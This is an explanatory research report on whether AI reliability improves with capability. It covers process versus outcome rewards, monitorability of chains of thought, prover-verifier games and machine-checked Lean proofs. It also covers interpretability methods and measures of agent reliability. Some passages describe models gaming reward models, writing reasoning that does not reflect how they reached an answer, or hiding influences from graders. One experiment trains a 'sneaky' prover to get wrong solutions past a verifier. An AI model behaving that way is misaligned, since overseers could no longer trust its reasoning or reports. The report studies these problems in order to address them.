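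Most earlier experiments stopped at 8 billion parameters. The largest model here has 235 billion and gained more than its smaller relatives, so there is less reason to worry that the gains will disappear with size. Capability may matter more than size. CoT Gradient and the informative-chain reward both target the link between the chain of thought and the output, and a model relies less on that link when it can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning. Disclosure training instills a habit that later training could undo, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* lists the effect of continued training as untested.

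A commercial developer would also combine these rewards with many others. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether reinforcement learning harms monitorability, and Kaufmann and colleagues' distinction between aligned and conflicting rewards suggests why combinations matter. In most of these experiments, the model lost no reward by admitting to an influence. If the developer also penalised answers that defer to the user, and the grader could see the chain, an honest admission would lower the reward. The developer would probably have to keep rewarding accurate reports of behaviour it dislikes, and correct that behaviour with a grader that cannot see the chain.

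## Does checking each reasoning step improve accuracy as well as soundness?

Checking each step makes a model's written reasoning sounder, and in most experiments accuracy has stayed the same or risen. The main exception is a 2024 experiment in which training a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check lowered its accuracy. The strongest results are in mathematics, where a program can check every step of a proof and models have become very good at writing proofs. However, even when a model's written argument is sound, it may not be the reasoning that led the model to its answer.

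### A wrong step and a right answer

Suppose 16 of a school's 64 pupils play chess, and a model has to say what fraction that is. It writes:

1. The fraction is 16/64.
2. Cross out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom.
3. That leaves 1/4.

The answer is right, but step 2 is nonsense. (The same trick turns 12/24 into 1/4.) An outcome reward looks only at the answer, so it gives this solution full marks, and training then makes crossing out digits more likely. Process supervision scores each step, so it would approve step 1 and reject step 2. For a solution with $T$ steps, the two rewards that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines come to this:

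$$\text{outcome reward} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{process reward} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the score for step $t$, given the question and the steps before it.

Soundness is separate from faithfulness, and the chess question can have any combination of the two:

| What the model did | What it wrote | Sound? | Faithful? |
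|---|---|---|---|
| Divided top and bottom by 16 | "Divide both by 16" | Yes | Yes |
| Crossed out the sixes | "Cross out the sixes" | No | Yes |
| Crossed out the sixes | "Divide both by 16" | Yes | No |
| Remembered the answer | "Cross out the sixes" | No | No |

A step reward depends only on what the model wrote. A model that simplifies a fraction by crossing out the sixes can therefore earn the full reward either by learning to divide or by learning to write that it divided while still crossing them out.

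### Training a model to grade steps

Developers usually can't have people grade every step during training, so they train a process reward model, which predicts whether each step is correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes one that OpenAI built from GPT-4. People labelled each step of solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step. They produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of the solutions shown to labellers had a wrong answer but a high score from the current reward model, because these were the most informative about its mistakes. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

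The score for a whole solution is the probability that every step is correct, which Lightman and colleagues calculate as a product:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

If the reward model gives the three steps of the chess solution probabilities of 0.99, 0.05 and 0.90, the solution scores about 0.04. A solution with step probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97 scores 0.90. To answer a question, the software has the language model write many solutions and keeps the one with the highest score.

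### The early results

Researchers at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison, on school mathematics. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, counted wrong final answers and also had people look for wrong steps behind the right ones. They treated imitation of human-written solutions as a form of process supervision, because it shows the model every step. These are some of their results for a model with 70 billion parameters:

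| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
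| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Supervising the steps made the reasoning much sounder but barely changed accuracy. The paper's headline improvement, from 14.0% to 3.4% of right answers containing a wrong step, is measured against an earlier, larger model from other researchers. The human-written solutions seem to have mattered more than the step labels, because an outcome reward model did about as well as a process reward model. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model's judgements matched the step labels better than the final-answer labels it was trained on, though they warn that this may be specific to their questions. The counts of wrong steps are also rough. The 12.4% in the table could be as low as 2.1% if both annotators had to agree on an error, or as high as 22.8% if one was enough.

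Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more step labels, and found a gain in accuracy too. Their process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which GPT-4 could not have seen in pretraining, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Process supervision still gave higher accuracy. They think Uesato and colleagues had too few step labels to see such a gain.

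OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) concluded that the method had a "negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain", meaning that it was safer and also performed better. Safety researchers, including those at the nonprofit Ought, already favoured supervising process over outcomes. The result suggested that developers would also have a commercial reason to do so.

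The claim covers only what Leike calls the performance tax and leaves out the labour of producing 800,000 labels. Lightman and colleagues used the reward model to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so that model's reasoning did not change. They graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so they showed a gain in accuracy but did not measure soundness. Uesato and colleagues had shown a gain in soundness with little change in accuracy.

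### Why developers went back to outcomes

From 2025 on, developers trained leading reasoning models mainly on outcomes. DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on R1 and dropped them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek's reasons were that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, and that a model in training will find ways to get high scores from the reward model without reasoning well. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that retraining the reward model takes a lot of computation, and that human patterns of reasoning might keep a model from finding better ones. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a process reward model is itself trained and can be biased, while a program that compares an answer with the known one is hard to fool.

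Step labels are also expensive, and the cheaper substitutes are less valuable. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual automatic method, in which a model finishes the solution many times from each step and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. *P2S* (2026) argues that this takes a prohibitive amount of computation when the reasoning is long. More fundamentally, the score doesn't measure whether a step is sound. Once the model has crossed out the sixes, nearly every attempt to finish will arrive at 1/4, so the worst step in the solution would get a nearly perfect score.

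An outcome reward misses more flawed reasoning when a model can easily reach the right answer by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models very rarely reached right answers through invalid reasoning on 500 competition mathematics problems, where a lucky guess is unlikely. When the models had to choose the better of two responses, where a random guess is right half the time, they often chose correctly but gave flawed reasons.

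### Steps that a program can check

One response to DeepSeek's objections is to supervise only claims that an ordinary program can check. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, call this verifiable process supervision and tested it mainly on chess. They first had models imitate 10,000 analyses in a fixed format, each of which lists candidate moves and gives the chance of winning after each one. A program can then find every claim by its position in the text and compare it with the rules of chess or the output of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. The reward during reinforcement learning is

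$$R = R_{\text{form}} + R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k, \qquad w_k \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{1 - \mu_k}{T}\right)$$

The first two terms reward correct format and a good final move, $r_k$ is the score for claims of type $k$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the claim scores count. Types with a lower running average of past scores, $\mu_k$, receive more weight. The temperature $T$ controls how much more, and a minimum weight keeps every type in the reward.

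The table compares this with rewarding only the outcome. In chess, consistency means the model chose the move its analysis rated highest. In school mathematics, it means the final answer matched the conclusion of its reasoning.

| Model and task | Training after imitation | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chess | None | 21.2% | 96.1% |
| | Outcomes only | 53.4% | 72.1% |
| | Outcomes and claims | 53.6% | 97.8% |
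| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, chess | None | 21.5% | 97.8% |
| | Outcomes only | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| | Outcomes and claims | 54.5% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, school mathematics | None | 44.6% | 82.1% |
| | Outcomes only | 76.0% | 62.1% |
| | Outcomes and claims | 76.3% | 88.9% |

After training on outcomes alone, the Llama-based model's chosen move contradicted its own analysis more than two-thirds of the time. In school mathematics, the percentages imply that at least 14% of the outcome-trained model's solutions had a right answer that didn't match the chain's conclusion. Adding rewards for the claims eliminated most of these mismatches without reducing accuracy. The share of correct arithmetic claims in the mathematics chains also rose, from 65.8% to 90.5%.

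Some of the improvement was inevitable, because the mathematics training directly rewarded correct arithmetic and consistency. Consistency also doesn't show that the analysis produced the move, and Kim and colleagues did not edit the analyses to see whether the moves changed. Still, the result counters the objection that good reasoning must reduce accuracy, at least for models of this size.

The method needs a program that can already supply the correct intermediate claims. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) extends the method to models that take a series of actions, but it uses a program that can solve the task to score each action. A language model is less useful to developers for tasks that a program can already solve, unless the skill it learns transfers to other tasks.

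### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Reward models that compare two responses are easy to train badly, because an outcome reward reinforces many verdicts that are correct only by luck. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly preferred response B. o3's reasoning cited response A's failure to keep to the limit or include the product's name. o3-mini's reasoning credited B for its emoji and its claim to be under 100 characters, and included none of the four reasons that human experts had given.

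Wang and colleagues measured the share of the experts' reasons that a model's own list recovers, which they call rationale consistency. Even the best of 19 leading models scored only about 0.4. They then trained a reward model with

$$R_{\text{final}} = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

so that a right verdict with none of the right reasons earns nothing. Rationale consistency rose to 37%, compared with 25% under outcome-only training. Accuracy rose too, by 3 points to 87.1% on the benchmark RM-Bench and by 7 points to 82.0% on JudgeBench. When they used this reward model to train another model, that model's creative writing also improved.

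This is better evidence for a negative tax than the chess results, and it comes from a task where lucky verdicts are common, so good reasons carry information that the verdict alone does not. But rationale consistency is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because it compares the model's reasons with people's reasons and not with what produced the verdict. (Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but their experiment gives no evidence of an intention to deceive.)

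### Writing for a weaker checker

A solution can be correct and still be hard to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes training a GPT-4-family model on school mathematics with rewards only for right answers. The model's solutions grew longer, often worked through the question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

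To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The large model, the prover, played two roles. In the helpful role it tried to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in the sneaky role it tried to get wrong ones accepted. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for the batch, let $c$ be 1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and let $h$ be 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. The prover's reward was

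$$r = \begin{cases} c\,h\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sneaky solutions gave the verifier practice at spotting subtle errors, and the helpful prover had to write clearly enough for the verifier to tell its solutions from the sneaky ones. By the end, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's, although the training used no human judgements. The helpful prover also solved many more problems than the original model, but fewer than the model rewarded only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the difference as 60% against 80%.

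Kim and Lee divide the work between two models. One solves the problem and is rewarded only for correctness. The other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, keeping the same answer. On school mathematics the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%, while their version of the original game reached 22.3%. That last figure may exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by training for legibility, because, as Kim and Lee point out, their prover could not reason before writing its proof. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. And they rewarded the translator for keeping the solver's answer, not its steps, so a translation can be easy to check without describing how the solver worked. Kirchner and colleagues accept that this is true of legibility in general, which lets a reader verify a solution while "ignoring how the prover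 reasoned about it".

Ordinary models show a weaker version of the trade-off. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) took about 84,000 chains from 12 open models, gave small models the first part of each, and checked whether they could finish the problem. Chains from more accurate models tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B ranked first in accuracy but 11th in how much its chains helped. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in helpfulness, and the correlation between the 12 models' overall rankings on the two measures is only about −0.17. A model can evidently do well on both, although Kimi's chains were long and repetitive.

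### Proofs that a machine checks

Machine-checked proof is the strongest case of reliability and capability advancing together. Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical statements and proofs. A discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) explains that Lean translates the code into a much simpler language, and a small program called the kernel checks the result. If any step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof. A reward for an accepted proof therefore depends on both the outcome and every step, so a model earns nothing for reaching a correct result through an invalid step.

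Models have become very good at writing machine-checked proofs. In August 2026 OpenAI published Astra's solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean proofs never use "sorry", which marks a missing step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, the computation for all ten cost roughly $2,000. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that a system from the company Axiom has sometimes produced a complete machine-checked proof of an open problem in about 24 hours.

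In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew three over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Such errors could more easily go unnoticed in the papers without it. But more than half the papers had no code, which shows that models can also find new results without a checker. Lean made many of these results more reliable, but the release doesn't show how much formal checking helped the model find them.

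Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the statement in the code, which may not be the statement in the paper. In an example from Xena, the code states that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers when $n$ is at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false ($0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$). Lean would accept it as valid code but reject any attempted proof. A more serious risk is a statement that is true but weaker than the one in the paper. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not said that it did. One of these papers proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

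Part of this checking can be automated. Comparator, a tool for Lean, takes a trusted version of the statement, confirms that the proof is of exactly that statement, and rejects any assumption not on an approved list, according to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. The kernel then checks the proof again. Because Lean has had a bug in its own checking, Comparator can also run a second kernel, according to its page on Reservoir. A person still has to confirm that the trusted statement means what mathematicians think it means. For Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, that involves checking about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked all of them.

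Machine checking also has drawbacks. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and checking it took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the new abilities but warn that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage. The method also works only for statements precise enough for a program to check, which excludes explanations of why someone stayed late.

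Even a perfect proof may not show how the model found it. The equation 8,051 = 83 × 97 proves that 8,051 is not prime, and anyone can check it by multiplying. The equation is equally sound whether the model tried one prime after another, noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², or remembered the factors from its training data. Long proofs leave out even more, including the failed attempts. OpenAI released a chain-of-thought walkthrough with each of Astra's ten proofs, but Lean checked only the proofs. Researchers would have to test a walkthrough like any other chain of thought to find out whether it describes how Astra reached the result.

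## Can a model's internal workings be made explainable without losing ability?

So far, a model's internal workings can be made only partly explainable without reducing its ability. Transformers with nearly all their connections removed contain mechanisms that people can follow step by step, but they need 100 to 1,000 times the computation of ordinary models of similar ability. A language model with named concepts built into its last step scores fairly close to ordinary models, though most of its computation remains unreadable. Tools applied after training can explain part of what a model does without changing its ability. Models can also learn to answer some questions about their own computations, and in one set of tests their answers were exactly right 64% to 83% of the time.

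### Why the internals are hard to read

A neuron in a language model is a number that the model computes for each token. Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, so researchers can't label each neuron with one concept and read off which concepts the model is using. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons, and each neuron belongs to many patterns.

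Here is how two neurons could store three concepts:

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding something | 1 | 0 |
| Generosity | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Wanting credit | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 has the same value for generosity and for wanting credit, so nobody could label it by watching it alone. The model loses little as long as the concepts rarely occur together. When they do, their patterns add up and interfere. For example, generosity and wanting credit together give −1 and 0, which looks like the opposite of hiding something.

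Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured this mixing in a small model whose neurons mostly stood for single concepts. When they compressed one part of the model into an ordinary, narrower part, each new neuron combined about 150 of the old ones.

### Removing most of the connections

One way to prevent the mixing is to give each neuron so few connections that it can't easily spread a concept over many places. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code this way in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights (the parameters that connect parts of the model) and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models.

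They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they deleted as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance, and called what remained a circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, another records which kind it was, and an attention head carries that record to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, and it could do the task with the rest of the model frozen at average values. Deleting circuits like it badly damaged performance, even with the rest of the model intact.

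Another circuit let the researchers predict a mistake. The model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. It did, and the model closed long nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability were susceptible to the same error. Correctly predicting a model's behavior on untested inputs is better evidence for an explanation than finding a small circuit.

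By Leike's measure, using 100 to 1,000 times the computation is a performance tax of 9,900% to 99,900%. When Gao and colleagues made a model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. But they could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that many of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, unlike weights in ordinary models.

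Sparse models may be more useful as guides to ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with translators between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. Gao and colleagues call this result preliminary.

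Korznikov and colleagues restricted activity instead of connections, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer of their main model to be active at once. To test whether the neurons were readable, they had GPT-4o-mini describe a neuron from the passages that activated it most, then use the description to pick out other passages that would activate it. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. One neuron responded to loud sounds, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

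They also trained 35 versions and fitted the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) to the width $M$ of the layers and the number $K$ of neurons allowed to be active:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

By this formula, a model can go from 64 active neurons to 8 with the same loss if its layers are made about 2.3 times as wide. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that readable models may therefore not have to perform worse. The increase in width was larger when compared with an ordinary model, though, since the one with matching loss had only an eighth as many neurons per layer. All of these models have five layers and were trained on short children's stories.

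A restriction can also fail to stop neurons from mixing concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes an early design that made neurons compete so that a few would dominate. The weaker neurons still held mixtures of concepts, and a later step in the network amplified them again. The survey also describes an option that takes less compute, fine-tuning a finished model so that each token draws on only a few earlier ones. That kept performance close to the original, but it makes only the attention readable.

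### Building named concepts into the last step

A concept bottleneck makes a model base its prediction on concepts that people have named. In the original version, a model that identifies birds in photographs might first score "red wing" and "hooked beak", then choose a species from those scores alone. *Chat-CBM* (2025) notes that this often lowers accuracy, because the model loses any information that the named concepts don't cover. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes hybrid designs that add a second, unlabelled route for the missing information. One of these, CB-LLM, trains the second route not to carry anything that the named concepts already cover.

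Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, took the hybrid design to 8 billion parameters. Their model, Steerling-8B, has over 33,000 named concepts and about three times as many unnamed ones that it learned by itself. Just before the model predicts a token, a concept module splits its internal state $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

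Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of the named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is the same for the unnamed ones, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The last step of a language model is linear, so the score for any token $y$ splits in the same way, where $W_y$ is the row of parameters for that token:

$$\text{score}_y = W_y \cdot \hat{k} \;+\; W_y \cdot \hat{u} \;+\; W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

The model's own arithmetic shows exactly how much a concept contributed to that score. In Steerling-8B, the two kinds of concept together account for 87.6% of the total size of the three terms.

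That figure is less impressive than it sounds because it counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones. If named concepts contribute 1.0 to a token's score, unnamed concepts 2.5 and the remainder 0.5, the concepts' share is 3.5/4, or 87.5%, even though three-quarters of the score comes from the unnamed concepts and the remainder. The split also explains only the last step. If "dishonesty" raises a word's score, the user still doesn't know why the 8-billion-parameter network underneath detected dishonesty.

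Because $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever remains, the three parts always add up to the original state. The concepts don't constrain the finished model. Training pushes the model to use them by randomly dropping some of the remainder and rewarding the module for recognising the right concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder altogether in a smaller model, but it lost so much ability that they put the remainder back.

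They claim that making a model interpretable worsens its performance by a small, fixed amount that doesn't grow with scale. To support this, they trained models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computation, and found that those with the module improved slightly faster as computation increased. This is partly because the list of concepts is the same for every model, so the module takes up a smaller share of larger models. It accounts for 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million and 4% in Steerling-8B, and would account for less than 1% in the largest models. The results don't establish what happens beyond the tested range. Extending the curves implies that models with the module would eventually predict text better than ordinary ones, which is hard to believe, and the margins of error are wide.

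At 8 billion parameters, there is no matching ordinary model to compare with. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Because it had less training, it might have scored lower than them even without the module. By a rough estimate, running the labelling model over 1.5 trillion tokens of training text took 2% as much computation as training Steerling-8B. Most of the extra effort is probably in the engineering, including building a list of concepts, since none existed at this scale.

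Named concepts should also let users control a model by strengthening or weakening individual concepts. This worked poorly in Steerling-8B before its last rounds of training. Adding a concept inside the model made it more evident in the text than requesting it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91 on a two-point scale), but the quality of the writing fell from 1.59 to 0.97. About a third of the concepts never became active, however much the researchers strengthened them. The researchers attributed this to the lack of such changes in the model's training, and added a training phase to address it.

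### Reading a finished model

Developers can avoid these drawbacks by training an ordinary model and studying it afterwards. A sparse autoencoder, the best-known tool for this, learns a long list of patterns and rewrites the model's internal state as the sum of a few of them. Researchers then label each pattern by looking at what activates it. A transcoder is similar, but it imitates how a layer transforms its input instead of only describing the layer's output.

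Usually no one knows which patterns a model really uses, so no one can check whether a tool has found them. Korznikov and colleagues could check because they had built a model with known units. They ran a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one of its layers, gave each the correct number of patterns, and measured how closely the results matched the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder averaged 0.709 and the sparse autoencoder 0.465. The sparse autoencoder, which is the more popular tool, therefore recovered the units rather badly on a model that should have been easy.

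Finding a pattern doesn't show that the model acts on it. For that, researchers intervene. In activation patching, they run the model on two versions of an input, copy the activations of some components $S$ from one run into the other, and measure the effect on a quantity $M$, such as the probability of an answer:

$$s_S = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{run with } S \text{ replaced})$$

Suppose the model in the Jordan example gives answer B a probability of 0.9 when the question contains "secretly". A researcher replaces the activations of one attention head with those from the question without the word, and the probability falls to 0.3. The head's effect is 0.6, so much of the word's influence passed through it. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, since a probe shows only that the information is present.

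A circuit fully explains a behaviour if it can produce the behaviour alone and the behaviour disappears without it. Barez and colleagues write in their survey that small circuits rarely pass both tests, and that circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, though they give no source for that range. The range also applies only to behaviours that researchers chose to study, so it doesn't mean that they understand 60% to 80% of a model. The unexplained part matters for safety because components outside the circuit may handle unusual cases. Barez and colleagues also write that papers often report hand-picked examples and leave out failures.

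Simpler tools may work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect. A probe trained on labelled examples has outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting such concepts, but it can't find a concept that nobody thought to label.

### Models that describe their own computations

Most users can't read a circuit, so it would help if the model could report the result in words. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this, using the tools above to produce the right answers. They asked the models what a given internal pattern responds to, how the output would change if someone replaced a given activation, and how the answer would change if a hint were removed from the question. For the last two, they made the change and recorded what happened.

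A model's prediction counted as correct only if it said both whether the output would change and what it would be. These are the results for explaining Qwen3-8B:

| Model giving the explanation | Replaced activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made a very large difference. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, although the hint mattered in about half the cases. Li and colleagues take Qwen's lead over Llama as evidence of "privileged access", meaning that a model can learn about its own workings more easily than another model can learn about them.

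The result on hints may have a less interesting explanation, which is that a copy of Qwen3-8B can work out what Qwen3-8B would say without the hint by answering the question itself, without inspecting anything. The older Llama-3-8B also described Llama-3.1-8B's internal patterns as well as Llama-3.1-8B did (77.0 against 76.2 out of 100), so being similar to the model seems to matter more than being the same model. Li and colleagues also find that explanations tend to be better when the two models' activations are similar. The answers are still just as useful to someone who only wants to know whether a hint mattered.

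The original model loses no ability, because Li and colleagues train a copy to explain it and leave the original unchanged, but a developer would have to run both. The descriptions of patterns also inherit errors from the tool that supplied the training labels, and the test with hints covered only answers given without a chain of thought. Cheah and colleagues found that a model that can answer such questions may still not volunteer the information.

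### A full pipeline, on paper

An explanation is most valuable when somebody can use it to fix a mistake. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, an Oxford research agenda by Barez from January 2026, describes how this might work, using the example of a doctor who asks a model why it suggested a diagnosis. The system tests hypotheses about the model's internals and reports that the model linked the patient's tiredness to iron deficiency, which is common at that age. The doctor replies that this patient belongs to a group in which the link doesn't hold. A software agent then finds the components responsible, compares several ways of editing them, makes the edit with the fewest side effects, and checks that the model still considers iron deficiency in other patients.

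Other systems already translate activations into language. Predictive Concept Decoders, for example, compress a model's internal state into 16 concepts and use them to predict its behaviour. Barez objects that they only read the model, and that they are designed to predict accurately when they should be judged by whether they help an expert catch more errors.

The agenda consists of eight research questions and planned experiments, and nobody has built the whole system. The system would also give up the main advantage of studying a finished model, which is that reading a model can't reduce its ability. Editing the model can, particularly if the circuit behind the edit explains only 60% to 80% of the behaviour. The edits are meant to be permanent and to apply to all similar patients, so one doctor's mistaken correction would affect those patients too.

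### Methods before goals

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the field invents methods before deciding what an explanation is for and how to tell whether it is good. Of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences, 77% proposed a new method, 11% formally defined their goal, and 11% included a user study.

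The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' in 88% of the 25 cases they checked. A 12% error rate hardly affects the 77% figure, but it is as large as the two smaller figures, so those could be very inaccurate.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. About 44% didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24% had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. 76% said the methods had helped at least moderately. The methods may have helped, but respondents could have said the same about explanations that were merely plausible.

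One objection is that deep learning succeeded long before anyone had a theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that explainability lacks the clear signal of progress that deep learning had in rising accuracy. They exempt research on internals that aims only at scientific understanding, which includes much of the work on circuits. Their criticism applies more strongly when developers offer the results as a reason to trust a model. Researchers can measure circuit size, the accuracy of neuron labels and the share of a score that passes through concepts, but none of these measurements shows that a doctor would notice a wrong diagnosis.

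### Where the cost falls

| Approach | Measured cost | As models grow | Largest model studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few connections (Gao and colleagues) | 100 to 1,000 times the computation for similar ability | Trade-off improves, then readability is hard to preserve | Tens of millions of surviving weights |
| Few active neurons (Korznikov and colleagues) | 8 times as many neurons per layer for equal loss | Not tested beyond small models | 5 layers |
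| Concept module (Madsen and colleagues) | 4% of parameters; no matched comparison of ability at full size | Share of parameters shrinks; effect on ability uncertain | 8 billion parameters |
| Tools applied afterwards | None to the model; computation and researchers' time | Circuits become larger and harder to follow | Commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Self-description (Li and colleagues) | None to the original; a second model to train and run | Not tested on larger targets | 8 billion parameters |

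Nobody seems to have published a model built to be readable that is close in size to the leading ones. The estimate that a concept module would take up less than 1% of such a model is based only on parameter counts, so it is little evidence of how well the model would perform. Finding out would be expensive, because the developer has to commit to the design before pretraining. A developer still has a working model if a tool for studying finished models fails, but may have to repeat the whole training run if a readable design does. A company in a close race would probably want much better evidence before taking that risk.

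## Do wider measures of reliability improve as models become more capable?

Some measures of reliability improve with capability and others hardly do. More capable agents break fewer rules, and their stated confidence is closer to their real success rate. But they are not much better at getting the same result when they repeat a task, or at recognising which tasks they will fail. The leading commercial models also rank differently on capability than on how often they guess, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will be more reliable in every way.

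### Four kinds of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. An average success rate doesn't tell an airline whether its customer service agent always fails on the same requests or fails at random. It also treats a misnamed folder and a deleted database as equally bad. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score agents on twelve measures in four groups:

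- **Consistency:** whether repeated attempts at a task have the same result, use similar actions and cost about the same.
- **Robustness:** whether accuracy holds up when someone rewords the instructions, a tool fails or data arrives in a different format.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's confidence tells the user when it is likely to be right.
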